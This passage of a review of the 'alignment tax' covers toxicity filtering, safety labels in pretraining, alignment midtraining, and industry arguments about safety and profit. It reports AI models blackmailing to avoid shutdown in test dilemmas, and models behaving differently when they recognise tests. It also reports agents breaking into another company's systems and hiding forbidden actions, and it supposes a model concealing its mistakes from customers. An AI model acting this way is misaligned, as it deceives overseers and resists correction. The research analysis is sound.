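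Whole corpora show a similar pattern. Mendu and colleagues estimate that 4.1% of pages in Common Crawl are toxic, compared with 3.9% in FineWeb and 2.1% in C4. FineWeb is Common Crawl text after deduplication, quality rules and URL blocking, and those steps seem to have changed the toxic share little. C4's lower share may be due to its list of banned words, although the corpora also come from different years. The prompt used to label the pages missed about a fifth of the toxic pages in a human-labelled test set, so the true shares could be somewhat different.

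Maini and colleagues propose that anyone who releases a corpus should publish a "data safety report card" with it. The card shows how harm scores are distributed across a sample of the text. It also shows how often certain phrases appear per million tokens, in 14 categories such as violent crime, hate and self-harm. A standard format would make corpora much easier to compare.

However, the phrase counts measure how much a corpus discusses harmful subjects, which is closer to Mendu's topical category than to the toxic one. The self-harm list includes "suicide hotline" and the hate list includes "hate speech", so a corpus full of advice on preventing suicide and fighting prejudice would look worse on both.

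Existing safety tools can also miss a lot. Maini's team tested the profanity checker that the Pile's makers had used, which flagged only 3.1% of the text that GPT-4o-mini scored 1 or above. Llama Guard, a moderation model from Meta, flagged 10.4%. These low figures are partly expected, because a score of 1 can mean nothing worse than "damn" or a mention of alcohol. But for more serious text, scored 3 or above, the profanity checker still flagged only 9.3% and Llama Guard 26.5%.

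### Which filters developers use, and what else they remove

Stranisci and Hardmeier also sorted the filtering methods in 55 technical reports on language models into eight groups. Five address harm directly: toxicity classifiers, word lists and other rules, address blocklists, human involvement in choosing or checking data, and a company's own safety policy. The other three are training only on trusted sources, starting from pages that people have recommended, and quality classifiers. These may reduce harm as a side effect, but they select for something else. For ten of the models surveyed, including GPT-4 and DeepSeek-V3, the reports describe no such filter.

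Safety filters differ widely in what they remove. One toxicity classifier flagged only 36% of the sentences that another flagged. The most frequent matches for one word list were about sex, while another list mostly matched terms related to race.

Safety filters also tended to remove more text about women. The list of sexual and obscene words removed 4.2% of mentions of Western women and 2.3% of mentions of Western men. Among the Western women in flagged sentences, the most common occupation was pornographic actor, so the filter was partly removing the kind of text it was meant to remove. Women still appear less often in the resulting corpus. The two quality classifiers instead removed more mentions of men.

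A developer could measure an alignment tax of zero on standard tests while the model had become worse at discussing particular groups of people.

### Can toxic text make a model easier to detoxify?

*When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) questions whether developers should remove toxic text at all. Li, Chen and colleagues, a different team from the Li and colleagues who wrote *Beyond Safe Data*, trained Olmo-1B, an open model with about a billion parameters, on C4 plus text from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for abusive posts. They varied the share of 4chan text from 0% to 25% and trained two models at each level.

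As expected, training on more toxic text made the models more toxic before any treatment, but the team's attempts to detoxify them had a surprising result. One method was direct preference optimization, the preference training that Yuan studied. Another was steering, which finds the direction in the model's internal activity that corresponds to toxicity and pushes the activity away from it as the model generates text.

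The table compares the model trained on C4 alone ("clean") with the one trained on 10% 4chan text ("mixed"). Toxigen and RealToxicityPrompts are sets of prompts that tend to draw out toxic text, and lower scores are better. Loss measures how badly the model predicts ordinary web text, so a rise in loss is a performance tax.

| Treatment | Toxigen, clean | Toxigen, mixed | RealToxicityPrompts, clean | RealToxicityPrompts, mixed | Loss, clean | Loss, mixed |
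|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 | 31.2 | 46.1 | 2.60 | 2.62 |
| Preference training | 38.9 | 27.5 | 29.7 | 13.0 | 2.71 | 2.73 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 | 24.8 | 20.1 | 2.63 | 2.65 |
| Medium steering | 28.3 | 8.2 | 20.4 | 14.3 | 2.72 | 2.85 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 | 13.3 | 7.1 | 2.88 | 3.23 |

The preference training results are the most convincing. The mixed model was much less toxic than the clean one on both sets of prompts, with nearly the same loss. Steering is harder to judge, because medium and strong steering damaged the mixed model more. It is fairer to compare the mixed model under medium steering with the clean model under strong steering, since their losses are almost equal. In that comparison, the mixed model was far less toxic on Toxigen (8.2 against 19.8) and slightly more toxic on RealToxicityPrompts (14.3 against 13.3). With ordinary supervised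 training on example answers, the mixed model's advantage was only about two points.

The proposed explanation is the kind of accidental overlap that Young described, in which a model has too few dimensions to keep its concepts separate. Li and colleagues define the entanglement of concept *i* as its largest overlap with any other concept:

Eᵢ = max |vᵢ · vⱼ|, over all j ≠ i

Here each v is a direction of length 1, so entanglement is 0 when a concept has its own direction and 1 when it shares a direction with another concept. If toxicity is highly entangled, pushing the model away from it also disturbs something unrelated. In a tiny artificial model with 12 concepts and 4 dimensions, giving a rare concept more training data lowered its entanglement.

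The evidence for Olmo-1B is more indirect. Simple classifiers applied to the model's internal activity recognised toxic text about one percentage point more accurately when the training data was 25% 4chan. This is consistent with a cleaner representation of toxicity, but it doesn't measure entanglement.

If the result holds for larger models, filtering out toxic text could raise the alignment tax of later training, because developers would have to damage the model's capabilities more to get the same reduction in toxicity. The result would also help explain why models that Maini's and Sam's teams trained only on safe text were easier to provoke into harmful answers. But the benefit of including toxic text depends on keeping the later steering or training in place. Someone who downloads the mixed model and runs it without either gets a more toxic model than the filtered one. The benefit also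 seemed to peak when around 10% to 15% of the training text was toxic.

### Unsafe output after strict filtering: the case of image generators

Image generators provide a cleaner test of how much filtering can achieve. In *No Safe Dose*, Friedrich, Helff and colleagues (2026) trained the same 1.2-billion-parameter model on sets of images that differed in how many were unsafe, such as those showing nudity, violence or weapons. They gave each trained model 10,000 prompts, 9,000 of them meant to elicit unsafe images, and used a classifier to judge the results.

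| Training images | Unsafe output |
|---|---|
| 9.6% unsafe | 26.4% |
| 1.2% unsafe (the original collection) | 20.6% |
| None that the main classifier flagged | 16.6% |
| None that any of four classifiers flagged | 13.6% |

Even after the strictest filter discarded another 14.7% of the images that the main classifier had passed, more than one in eight outputs was still unsafe. Unsafe images that the main classifier missed probably can't account for this, since only 1% of the images it passed were flagged by a majority of the other three classifiers. Friedrich's team thinks the model combines things it learned from safe images into unsafe ones. For example, a model trained on images of knives and people could presumably generate an image of a stabbing.

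These rates were measured with the model under attack. On the 1,000 ordinary prompts, about 1% of outputs were unsafe regardless of the training data. Filtering also had no measurable effect on image quality, which is consistent with the near-zero alignment taxes in the text experiments.

The team then trained each model a little further on a small collection of attractive images, all of which the four classifiers considered safe. This quality curation made every model less safe. Unsafe output from the model trained without flagged images rose from 16.6% to 25.3%. Friedrich and colleagues suggest that a model that produces more realistic images will also produce more recognisable unsafe ones.

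### When can a quality filter be expected to improve safety?

A quality filter should reduce toxic language when the toxic text in a corpus is the kind of text the filter is designed to reject. A classifier trained on educational pages will probably reject pornographic spam and abusive comment threads, but one trained on material like novels and popular Reddit links will probably keep similar text, and the toxic share may then rise. A developer can check this before training a model by running a harm classifier on the corpus before and after quality filtering and comparing survival rates. Even a filter that reduces toxicity might make what remains harder to train away, if Li and Chen's results apply.

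Dangerous knowledge is a worse case for quality filtering. An educational classifier selects for accurate, well-organised explanations, including those of how to culture a pathogen, so it could easily concentrate the most useful dangerous text while removing the confused and wrong versions. The filter that worked in *Deep Ignorance* was built for dangerous biology, and there is little reason to expect the same result from a filter that ignores the subject of the text.

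There is even less reason to expect quality filtering to improve an AI's own dispositions, such as whether it deceives people or resists correction, because novels, news articles and research papers about misbehaving AIs are often well written. Tice and colleagues' baseline model was trained on DCLM's heavily filtered text and still often chose the misaligned action. Safety filtering may not be enough either, because a model can combine harmless knowledge and skills into harmful behaviour, as Li and colleagues argue in *Beyond Safe Data*.

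## How do the pretraining claims compare with the human-feedback ones?

The human-feedback experiments of 2021 and 2022 found larger capability gains than the pretraining experiments did, but the pretraining experiments used better baselines. Neither group shows that training a model to avoid harm makes it more capable. With both methods, better behaviour has sometimes failed to carry over to situations unlike those in training, so how reliably a method improves behaviour matters as well as the size of its tax.

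### Human preferences in pretraining

Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, applied the idea behind human-feedback training to pretraining. They argued that guiding a model from the start works better than letting it learn bad behaviour from the web and then trying to train it out. They trained models with 124 million parameters on 3.3 billion tokens. They trained each model to do one of three things: avoid offensive language, avoid revealing personal information, or write Python code that follows PEP 8, the language's style guide.

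The method that did best overall was conditional training, which has four steps:

1. An automatic scorer rates every sentence or line of code in the corpus.
2. The developer puts a "good" marker before each segment that reaches a threshold and a "bad" marker before the rest.
3. The model trains on all of the text, markers included, so it still learns from the bad segments.
4. When someone uses the model, the developer starts its output with the "good" marker, and the model continues with the kind of text that usually follows it.

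Despite the paper's title, automated tools rather than people scored the training text: a classifier for toxic comments, a detector of personal information and a program that checks code against PEP 8, the Python style guide. The PEP 8 goal is arguably about quality rather than safety, since a developer who cared only about selling a coding tool would also want tidy code.

Conditional training lowered the average toxicity score of the model's output from 0.0141 to 0.0011. To see what this cost in capability, Korbak's team first measured how far each model was from GPT-3, which was far more capable. They took 4,096 passages that GPT-3 had written and calculated

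distance = average of log (GPT-3's probability for the passage ÷ the model's probability for it)

A model that assigned the same probabilities as GPT-3 would have a distance of zero. The team treated a small distance as a sign of capability, but noted that the measure favours ordinary pretraining because GPT-3 was trained that way. A model that no longer writes insults is further from GPT-3, but not necessarily less capable.

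The other tests were more direct. Conditional training slightly beat ordinary pretraining on Lambada, the test of predicting a passage's last word. On GLUE, a set of language-understanding tasks, it roughly matched ordinary pretraining after the team had trained every model on each task. Anthropic's large models showed a similar pattern in 2022, beating their baselines without solved examples and matching those baselines when given examples. On HumanEval, the coding test, conditional training did worse than ordinary pretraining.

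The measures also gave conflicting results for filtering. For code, the team used a 12-billion-parameter coding model as the reference instead of GPT-3. Measured by distance from that model, filtering out badly styled code caused the largest capability loss of any method. Yet filtering was the only method that matched ordinary pretraining on HumanEval when each model had a hundred attempts at a problem. A researcher could therefore have reported a large tax or almost none for the same model, depending on the measure. Korbak and colleagues claim only that alignment and capability "might not be at odds" on many practical tasks, not that the tax is negative.

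Starting early improved alignment. A model that got markers throughout training had a personal-information score of 0.0013, against 0.0018 for one that got them only in the second half. An automated search for prompts that provoke leaks took ten rounds to make the model with markers throughout leak as much as a late-trained model did after one.

The remaining extra computation comes from scoring the whole corpus. The toxicity classifier was about as big as the model, so scoring added roughly a third to the computation. Korbak's team expected the share to be low in practice because the scorer can be much smaller than the model. For a model with 100 billion parameters, the same classifier would add less than 0.1%. But a classifier that small can detect rude language more easily than subtle deception, so a more ambitious aim would probably need a scorer that uses more computation.

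### How the two sets of evidence differ

| | Human-feedback experiments | Pretraining experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Usual baseline | The model before it became an assistant | A model trained on similar text without the safety step |
| Likely source of any gain | Easier access to existing ability | Better or differently presented text, or noise |
| Largest models | 52 billion parameters at Anthropic, 175 billion at OpenAI | Mostly 1.7 to 6.9 billion |
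| Who judges | People judge helpfulness, and standard tests measure ability | Standard tests measure ability, and other AI models often judge helpfulness and harm |
| Main remaining costs | Paying raters and training each new model | Scoring or writing text and repeating pretraining |

The difference in baselines partly explains why the pretraining gains are smaller. In most of the pretraining experiments, both models go through similar post-training before the capability tests, so neither gets an advantage from learning to answer questions, which was the main source of the 2022 gain. A developer can't add the two gains together and call the sum a benefit of safety, because any competent assistant already has the 2022 gain.

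A real gain from pretraining could be worth more than one from human feedback. Human feedback mostly helped models use what they already knew, and a user could get much of the same benefit with a good prompt. Different pretraining text can teach a model facts or methods that no prompt would bring out of the baseline model. But it is hard to tell whether safety caused such a gain, because the new text may just be cleaner or more varied.

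The near-zero pretraining results may not hold for larger models. Anthropic's bonus appeared only in models with more than about ten billion parameters, and most of the pretraining studies used only smaller ones. If pretraining interventions behave similarly, these studies would have missed the gain, but there is no strong reason to expect that they do. Small models may have shown an alignment tax in 2022 because they could not easily learn to be assistants without losing other skills, and learning from slightly altered text is a different task.

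The choice of judge can also change which model looks better. In *Beyond Safe Data*, Li and colleagues used GPT-5.4-mini to compare three models' answers with reference answers from an older OpenAI model. SafeLM, the model from *Safety Pretraining*, won 38% of its comparisons and the team's standard model won 23%, although the same judge had rated SafeLM less helpful. SafeLM's longer training probably helped it win. The judge's instructions also listed safety as one of five criteria, so the win rate partly measures alignment, not just capability. Human raters can mix the two in the same way.

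Mistakes in pretraining interventions are also expensive to fix. A team that dislikes the result of post-training can change the data and try again from the same base model, but changing an intervention made throughout pretraining means starting over. However, a developer can reuse a labelled or rewritten corpus for many models.

### Safety labels in one stage or both

In June 2026, Li and colleagues published experiments that allow a direct comparison of the two stages. Unlike Korbak's markers, Li's safety labels come after the text they apply to.

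The 1.7-billion-parameter model was trained with labels in neither stage, one stage or both. Without labels, the attack that starts a harmful answer succeeded 64% of the time. The rate was 65% with labels only in pretraining, 18% with labels only in post-training, and 7.5% with labels in both. Pretraining labels did not help on their own, probably because ordinary post-training text has no labels and the model stopped writing them. Labelling the post-training text, which is the cheaper stage, gave most of the improvement, but labelling the pretraining text as well removed more than half of the remaining failures.

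Part of the reason is that the model got better at recognising harm. With labels in both pretraining and post-training, it caught 91% of unsafe responses, compared with 80% with labels only in post-training. However, the share of its warnings that were wrong also rose, from about 2% to 5%.

The capability comparison is less complete because Li's team left out the post-training-only model, so the 0.8-point loss could have come from either stage. Labelling the corpus with a 0.6-billion-parameter classifier also added at least 12% to the computation for a 1.7-billion-parameter model, by the same rule of thumb as before.

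Pretraining labels might add less in bigger models. Across models from 135 million to 4 billion parameters, labelling data in both pretraining and post-training always gave better recognition of unsafe text than labelling it only in post-training, but the post-training-only models improved quickly with size. Li and colleagues suggest that developers of larger models could label only a later part of the corpus.

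The safety gain also depended on who controlled the model afterwards. Li's team imagined a company that lets customers fine-tune its model, or train it a little further on their own data. The company mixes about 30 of its own examples into the customer's data and starts each answer with the marker that opens a safety label. With these precautions, the model complied with no harmful requests after fine-tuning on school maths and with 7% after fine-tuning on harmful answers. Without them, it complied with about 21% and 80%, respectively.

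A model with labels in both pretraining and post-training kept the habit longer under harmful fine-tuning than one with labels only in post-training. This helps a company that keeps its model on its own servers. If the company publishes the parameters, anyone can skip the precautions, and most of the protection is lost.

### What does the developer get for the tax?

The size of an alignment tax means little without knowing what the training achieved. Korbak is also the first author of OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, from March 2026, which tested Tice and colleagues' idea on a model similar to o4-mini, one of OpenAI's reasoning models. One copy trained on 340 million tokens about well-behaved AIs, another trained on the same amount about misbehaving AIs, and a third skipped this step. All three then received the same reasoning training and no safety training.

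The three models did not differ significantly on a science test and a programming test, so the performance tax was about zero. Their alignment scores depended on how closely the test resembled the training text:

- On multiple-choice questions about fictional AIs, the model that had read about well-behaved AIs did best and the one that had read about misbehaving AIs did worst. The gap was smaller for questions drawn from an AI safety textbook, which were less like the training text.
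- In chat tests of deception, blackmail and similar behaviour, those two models had similar scores on all but two tests. Each did better on one of the two.
- On agent tasks, in which a model acts over several steps and may have a chance to cheat, the average scores of all three models were not significantly different.

On the chat tests, both models trained on extra text did at least as well as the one trained without it. OpenAI suggests that training on any text about alignment may have mattered more than how the AIs in the text behaved. Further reinforcement learning had a larger effect than either set of documents.

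This is good evidence that a model can improve a lot on Tice-style questions while its behaviour in realistic settings changes little. It doesn't rule out a broader effect from more text or from text added throughout pretraining, neither of which OpenAI tried.

The documents may also work better when alignment training follows them. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on documents discussing the rules that a developer wants them to follow, and then did alignment training. Two models with identical alignment training developed different values because their documents discussed different rules. They also report that this method substantially reduced misbehaviour by agents. OpenAI had deliberately left out safety training, so its documents had no such training to influence. The two studies also used different documents, and either difference could explain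 why Li, Wichers and colleagues got a better result.

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) explains more clearly how a narrow gain can mislead. Anthropic tested models on fictional dilemmas in which an AI agent could, for example, blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down. An older model, Claude Sonnet 4, misbehaved in 22% of cases. Training it on about 10,000 similar dilemmas in which the assistant behaved well reduced this only to 15%. Training it on answers that also explained the ethical reasoning reduced it to about 3%, and adding more such data reduced it to about 1%.

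But this training did not reduce misbehaviour in separate automated audits, which cover a wider range of situations. Kutasov and colleagues call the approach risky because it makes misalignment harder to detect without removing much of it. They got better results by training Claude to advise users who faced ethical dilemmas themselves. This dataset had 3 million tokens, compared with 85 million for the larger set of test-like dilemmas, but it improved behaviour on the original test about as much and gave the best overall result in the audits.

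Documents about Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave, also helped. Together with stories about well-behaved AIs, they cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. In a separate experiment on a smaller model, the improvement from constitution documents lasted through later reinforcement learning. So text in the style of pretraining data can produce broader and more durable alignment than OpenAI found, at least when the text explains the reasons for good behaviour and is followed by other alignment training.

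Human-feedback training has had the same trouble with unfamiliar situations. Kutasov's team attributes much of Claude 4's misbehaviour to safety training that consisted almost entirely of chat, which had been enough for a chatbot but did not prepare the model to act as an agent with tools. The low tax that Bai and colleagues reported in 2022 was likewise for better behaviour in conversation, and it doesn't measure the tax for making agents safe.

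Other recent evidence on generalization is mixed. The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers show small doses of "beneficial trait" training make AI models* reports on reinforcement learning that rewarded traits such as truthfulness and concern for people's well-being. A small share of this data improved scores on 44 of 53 benchmarks, and health scores rose even without health or science data. Health benchmarks can reward honesty and care for the patient as well as knowledge, so some of this apparent negative tax on medical ability may be the improvement in alignment counted again.

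Lindsey (2026) is more pessimistic. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, written on behalf of the Anthropic team that studies what happens inside models, Lindsey says that alignment training often generalizes poorly and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. The post also mentions recent cases of AI systems attacking real computer systems and trying to hide forbidden actions. Lindsey's judgement carries some weight because it came from the same company as *Teaching Claude Why*, seven months later, though it is a general assessment rather than a single experiment.

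Alignment gains are also harder to measure than capability gains. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes test scores as proxies for behaviour in situations that nobody can test exhaustively. Models may also act differently when they recognise a test. In one OpenAI study, models that often reasoned about being tested respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests. Models with better test scores still tended to behave better in real use, so the tests were useful for ranking models even when they gave the wrong rate of misbehaviour. Lindsey adds that newer models do more of their thinking without writing it down, which makes misbehaviour harder to catch by reading their output.

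### Why a narrow alignment gain weakens the claim

Suppose a baseline model scores 50 on capability tests and misbehaves in 20% of agent tasks. Adding safety text raises its score to 51 and greatly improves its answers to multiple-choice ethics questions, but the model still misbehaves in 20% of agent tasks. If "aligned" means answering those questions well, the performance tax is 50 − 51 = −1. But a developer who needs a trustworthy agent doesn't have one yet. If further training makes the agent behave and lowers the capability score to 47, the tax for a trustworthy agent is 50 − 47 = +3.

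Weak interventions also tend to show a low alignment tax. In Huang and colleagues' experiments on reasoning models, the kind of safety training with the lower tax left about half of the harmful answers in place. Skipping safety training would have had no tax at all, so a method with a lower tax is better only if it achieves about the same alignment. Researchers should check this on tests unlike the training data. OpenAI's three models had no measurable performance tax, but they also had no measurable alignment gain on agent tasks.

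If later training removes a model's good behaviour but leaves its extra capability, the developer ends up with a stronger model that is no more aligned than the baseline. Researchers therefore need to measure capability and alignment in the same model after all its training, and again after fine-tuning if users will be able to change it. Tice and colleagues measured both in their post-trained models but found a capability loss. The broadest alignment gains, such as those from Kutasov's advice data, come from experiments designed to measure behaviour rather than the effect on capability.

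## What are negative tax claims used to argue for?

People use negative tax claims, and looser claims that safety benefits developers, to argue that developers should adopt a method because it is profitable, that alignment research is acceptable even if it makes AI more capable, that safety and commercial success don't conflict, and that AI companies don't need new binding rules. A negative tax is a good reason for a developer to adopt the particular method that has it, but a poor reason to do without rules, because making AI safe may require other methods with a high alignment tax.

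### AE Studio's case for research that raises capability

AE Studio wrote *the case for a negative alignment tax* in 2024 partly to argue against avoiding alignment research that might also make AI more capable. Some people who worry about AI avoid such research because powerful AI could then arrive before anyone knows how to control it. AE Studio had surveyed more than a hundred grant-funded alignment researchers. About 70% disagreed that researchers should avoid alignment work that has "some probability" of advancing capabilities, and about 65% disagreed that alignment and capabilities are mutually exclusive goals. The respondents had expected their colleagues to be more hostile to capability work.

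The survey is weaker support than it looks. As one commenter pointed out, "some probability" can be tiny, and "mutually exclusive" means no overlap at all. A researcher could reject both statements and still refuse to work on anything likely to speed up AI much.

AE Studio argues that the financial rewards for building more powerful AI are so large that the industry will keep moving towards it, which it calls a "trillion dollar attractor state". It concludes that any realistic plan has to end with AI that is highly capable and doesn't threaten humanity's survival. If the properties that make a system safe also make it capable, developers who only want capability will build the safe kind. A tax of zero would give them no reason to either avoid or prefer aligned systems, so AE Studio thinks a negative tax would be better. Its best case is a technique that is guaranteed to remove the existential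 risk and is so useful that nobody could compete without it.

AE Studio offers three kinds of example, which it calls a basic proof of concept:

- Human-feedback training makes a model's output less toxic, and the leading labs all use it because they would fall behind otherwise.
- Process supervision rewards each step of a model's reasoning, not just the final answer. AE Studio credits it for the performance of OpenAI's o1, which was better at multi-step problems and did four times as well on a test of resistance to jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around safety training).
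- Prosocial designs would build concern for others into an AI's own goals, drawing on theories of empathy and of how people model other minds. AE Studio expects that such a system wouldn't want to kill everyone and might also gain social skills.

None of these is a clear case of a negative tax. The gain from human feedback could have come entirely from training models to be helpful. A commenter noted that OpenAI neither confirms nor denies in its public documents that o1 used process supervision, so the effect of process supervision can't be inferred from o1's scores. The prosocial designs were a proposal, with no measured gain.

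Another commenter suggested a fourth kind, large synthetic datasets that show good human values or powerful AIs obeying people. Companies already make synthetic data to improve their models, so even selfish developers might accept this method. AE Studio agreed that it could have a negative tax. Tice and colleagues later tested a similar method, and their models behaved better but lost 2 to 4 points on capability tests.

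AE Studio accepts that trade-offs between performance and alignment will remain, but claims that some techniques shift the whole trade-off curve. Suppose a developer can build any system whose capability and safety scores add up to 120, and chooses 80 for capability and 40 for safety. A new technique raises the total to 140. The developer could now choose 90 and 50, which is better in both respects, but could also choose 100 and 40, which is no safer than before, or 105 and 35, which is less safe. AE Studio hopes for techniques in which gains in capability and safety can't be separated, but human-feedback training isn't one of them, since Anthropic also used it to train a helpful-only model.

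AE Studio also wrote in the post that it did not think it wise to "plow ahead" with capability work without robust techniques of this kind. It called safetywashing, in which a company presents a capability gain as progress in safety, a real and continuing concern. So the post doesn't support the conclusion that any capability research is acceptable if a safety team does it.

Even the narrower conclusion depends on safety research having little effect on how fast AI advances. One critic objected that human feedback makes AI more valuable, which encourages companies to build more of it. AE Studio replied that the world is moving ahead at full speed anyway. Most individual research projects probably do have little effect on that pace, but this is harder to believe of human-feedback training, which helped turn text predictors into products that people would pay for.

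### Telling policymakers that alignment pays

In February 2025, AE Studio applied the argument to US policy in *Alignment can be the ‘clean energy’ of AI*. Vice President JD Vance had recently told a summit in Paris that the subject should be "AI opportunity" instead of "AI safety". AE Studio thought policymakers would be more receptive if they heard that "on balance, alignment is not a cost". It also thought companies would adopt alignment methods because the methods produce better products.

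AE Studio's "clean energy" post compares alignment to solar power, which cost $100 per watt in the 1970s and now costs less than $0.30. It also mentions Georgetown, a traditionally conservative city in Texas that switched to renewable energy in 2015 because wind and solar were cheaper and their prices more stable. Three days later, Rosenblatt (2025), in *Alignment can be the “Military-Grade Engineering” of AI*, reused the post's opening almost word for word under a title that might appeal to a different audience, but neither comparison is evidence about AI.

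The evidence is a list of ten papers, and much of it doesn't fit the claim. By AE Studio's own summaries, the main finding of four papers is better accuracy at maths, common-sense questions or planning, with no mention of less harmful behaviour. Another paper, by Lin and colleagues, found a way to reduce the capability loss from human-feedback training, which means that training had a positive tax. The best example is probably Aligner, a small model that corrects a larger one's answers to make them more helpful, harmless and honest, but running it takes extra computation.

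AE Studio proposed that the government offer computing credits, grants or preferential contracts to companies that use the best alignment methods, "without penalizing nonadoption". A commenter asked whether officials could tell real safety work from capability work labeled as safety. This problem matters more for a subsidy than for a company's own choice of method, because a subsidized company gets paid even if the method does nothing for safety.

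### Safety as a selling point

Company leaders seldom mention a negative alignment tax, but some make the similar claim that safety work helps sales. Kahn (2025), in *Anthropic is all in on ‘AI safety’*, quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on the "synergies" between the company's safety work and building models that appeal to businesses. "Businesses value trust and reliability," Amodei says. A Salesforce executive told Kahn that customers in finance and health care had pushed Salesforce towards Anthropic because they thought Anthropic's model was more secure.

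This is decent evidence that some safety work helps sell a model, but it doesn't show how much. Kahn also reports that Claude won business customers largely because it was better than its rivals at tasks such as coding. A customer who chose it for coding would have been just as likely to buy an equally capable model from a less careful company.

Two months later, Amodei was less cheerful. He said in a podcast interview that Anthropic was under great commercial pressure and that its people "make it even harder for ourselves because we have all this safety stuff" (quoted in Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Anthropic was supposed to be a ‘safe’ alternative to OpenAI*). In September, Mills (2026) reported in *The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox* that industry insiders think the AI race may be incompatible with safety.

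Amodei's two statements are compatible. A bank will pay for a model that follows instructions and doesn't reveal company secrets. It has much less reason to pay for research on controlling future models, or for the weeks a developer delays a release, because most of the benefit goes to people who aren't the developer's customers. A company can therefore earn money from some of its safety work and lose money on safety overall.

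### Arguing that AI needs no new rules

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, went further in September 2026 and said that AI needs no new laws because market forces can manage the risks (Ingham, 2026, *Nvidia's Jensen Huang says AI needs no new laws or regulations*). According to Inc. Russia, Huang told a Salesforce conference that developers don't have to choose between safety and speed. He said that a company releases a product only when it is confident that the market will accept it, and that safety is an engineering question, not a legal one. Altman said at the same conference that AI companies could build the technology without significant harm to society.

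Huang's argument covers only products that reach the market, because customers can't reject a model that nobody is selling. In July 2026, during a cybersecurity test, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Many of the publicly known incidents of this kind involved internal models that OpenAI never planned to release, according to Mint's *OpenAI scraps release of new AI model over safety concerns*.

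The claim that safety is free is also an odd reason to oppose requiring it. If a method makes models better at no extra cost, a law requiring it should cost companies little. Opponents would need a different argument, for example that officials would choose the wrong method, that paperwork would be expensive, or that the law would keep companies from switching to a better method.

The claim can also support a requirement. AE Studio itself suggested that computing centres on federal land be required to reserve a share of their capacity for "capability-friendly" alignment research. A company is less likely to oppose this if it expects the research to improve its models.

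How affordable a rule is also depends on the company's size. Leike noted in *Distinguishing three alignment taxes* that most of the development cost of aligning a language model doesn't depend on the model's size, so a cost that is small for a large developer could take up much of a small one's budget. This lends some support to a complaint that Kahn reports from David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser. Sacks accused Anthropic of "regulatory capture", meaning that it exaggerated threats to win rules that it was best placed to follow. But who bears the cost has little bearing on whether the rules would reduce risk.

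In *Slippery slop*, Lina Khan, a former chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, argues against relying on companies to regulate themselves, after President Trump promised "tremendous self-regulation". She points to Meta, which began overseeing its own behaviour around 2018. Jury trials later revealed that it had concealed evidence of serious harm to children and teenagers. Khan wants regulators to enforce existing law and Congress to consider mandatory testing and independent supervision. Meta had a commercial reason to hide a safety problem instead of fixing it, but one social media company's record doesn't prove that AI companies will behave the same way.

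Some developers, including OpenAI, want common standards because caution is expensive. Leike had argued earlier that companies in a highly competitive market can't afford a significant alignment tax unless someone enforces universal standards. A few methods with a negative tax wouldn't remove the need for standards if the full set of necessary methods still cost money.

### Would developers adopt a profitable method anyway?

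If a method pays for itself, developers may adopt it without any encouragement, so a campaign for it may do little for safety. What matters is how many more developers use it because of the campaign:

benefit of promotion = safety gain × (adoption with promotion − adoption without it)

Suppose two methods would each make the AI industry safer by 10 units if every developer used them. The first is profitable, and promoting it raises adoption from 95% to 97%, which adds 0.2 units of safety. The second is expensive, and promoting it raises adoption from 5% to 25%, which adds 2 units. Promoting the expensive method does ten times as much good, even though far fewer developers end up using it.

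The example assumes that developers can be persuaded to pay for the expensive method. If promotion raised its adoption only from 5% to 6%, it would add just 0.1 units, and promoting the profitable method would add more. Cheap methods also spread faster. Getting developers to adopt a profitable method a year earlier could matter a lot if dangerous systems arrive within that year, even if every developer would have adopted it eventually.

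Early promotion can also decide which method becomes standard. Several methods may raise capability by about the same amount but differ in how much safety they add, and a developer who cares only about capability could pick any of them. Once a company has built its tools and collected its data for one method, switching is expensive. OpenAI reused data and code to align its models faster, which would also have given it a reason to stay with the same method. AE Studio's strategy makes most sense in this situation, because promotion could get the industry to settle on the safer of two equally profitable methods.

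Companies may also invest too little in inventing alignment methods, even when those methods would be profitable for the industry to adopt. A company that pays for alignment research bears the whole cost, while its competitors can copy anything it publishes. Solar power fits this pattern. AE Studio itself attributes the fall in solar prices to research, policy support and growing scale, so the example supports public funding more than it supports leaving safety to the market.

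### Expensive methods may still be necessary

The methods that have a negative tax today may not be enough for more capable systems. Leike expected existing alignment techniques to stop working at some point. Human-feedback training, for example, will run into trouble when models do work that people can't easily evaluate. Leike thought developers would then need AI systems to help evaluate that work, and the infrastructure for that was still under development. In a footnote to *Alignment can be the ‘clean energy’ of AI*, AE Studio also calls the methods on its list highly unlikely to be sufficient for superintelligent systems, and warns that more capable models have more ways to get around oversight.

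Researchers disagree about how much alignment work remains. Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* describes the researcher Adrià Garriga-Alonso, who left a safety job because he thought current strategies would be enough. It also describes David Dalrymple, who cut his estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction from 40–50% to 5–8%, even if alignment makes no further progress. Transformer itself considers some of the biggest problems far from solved. A low tax on current methods is most of what matters if Garriga-Alonso is right, but if Transformer is right, the total depends mainly on methods whose tax nobody has estimated yet.

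Competition may also leave expensive alignment methods unused, because developers will adopt the profitable ones first. A survey of the methods in common use would then show only low taxes, even if safety also required the expensive ones.

### A method that hides failures can sell well

Customers can reward only the safety they can see. Suppose a model makes 10 serious mistakes in every 1,000 tasks. One safety method prevents 5 of them, and customers notice the other 5. A second method prevents only 1 but leads the model to conceal 7 of the remaining 9, so customers notice 2. With the second method, the model makes almost twice as many mistakes as with the first, but it looks more reliable and may sell better.

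One critic of AE Studio's 2024 post argued that human-feedback training teaches models to avoid actions that people can recognise as bad, which makes the remaining problems harder to find. On this view, the training's commercial success is bad news. AE Studio replied that without such training, models would give anyone who asked instructions for making anthrax. Preventing that is a real benefit, but people easily recognise this kind of failure, so the reply doesn't address the concern about failures that people miss.

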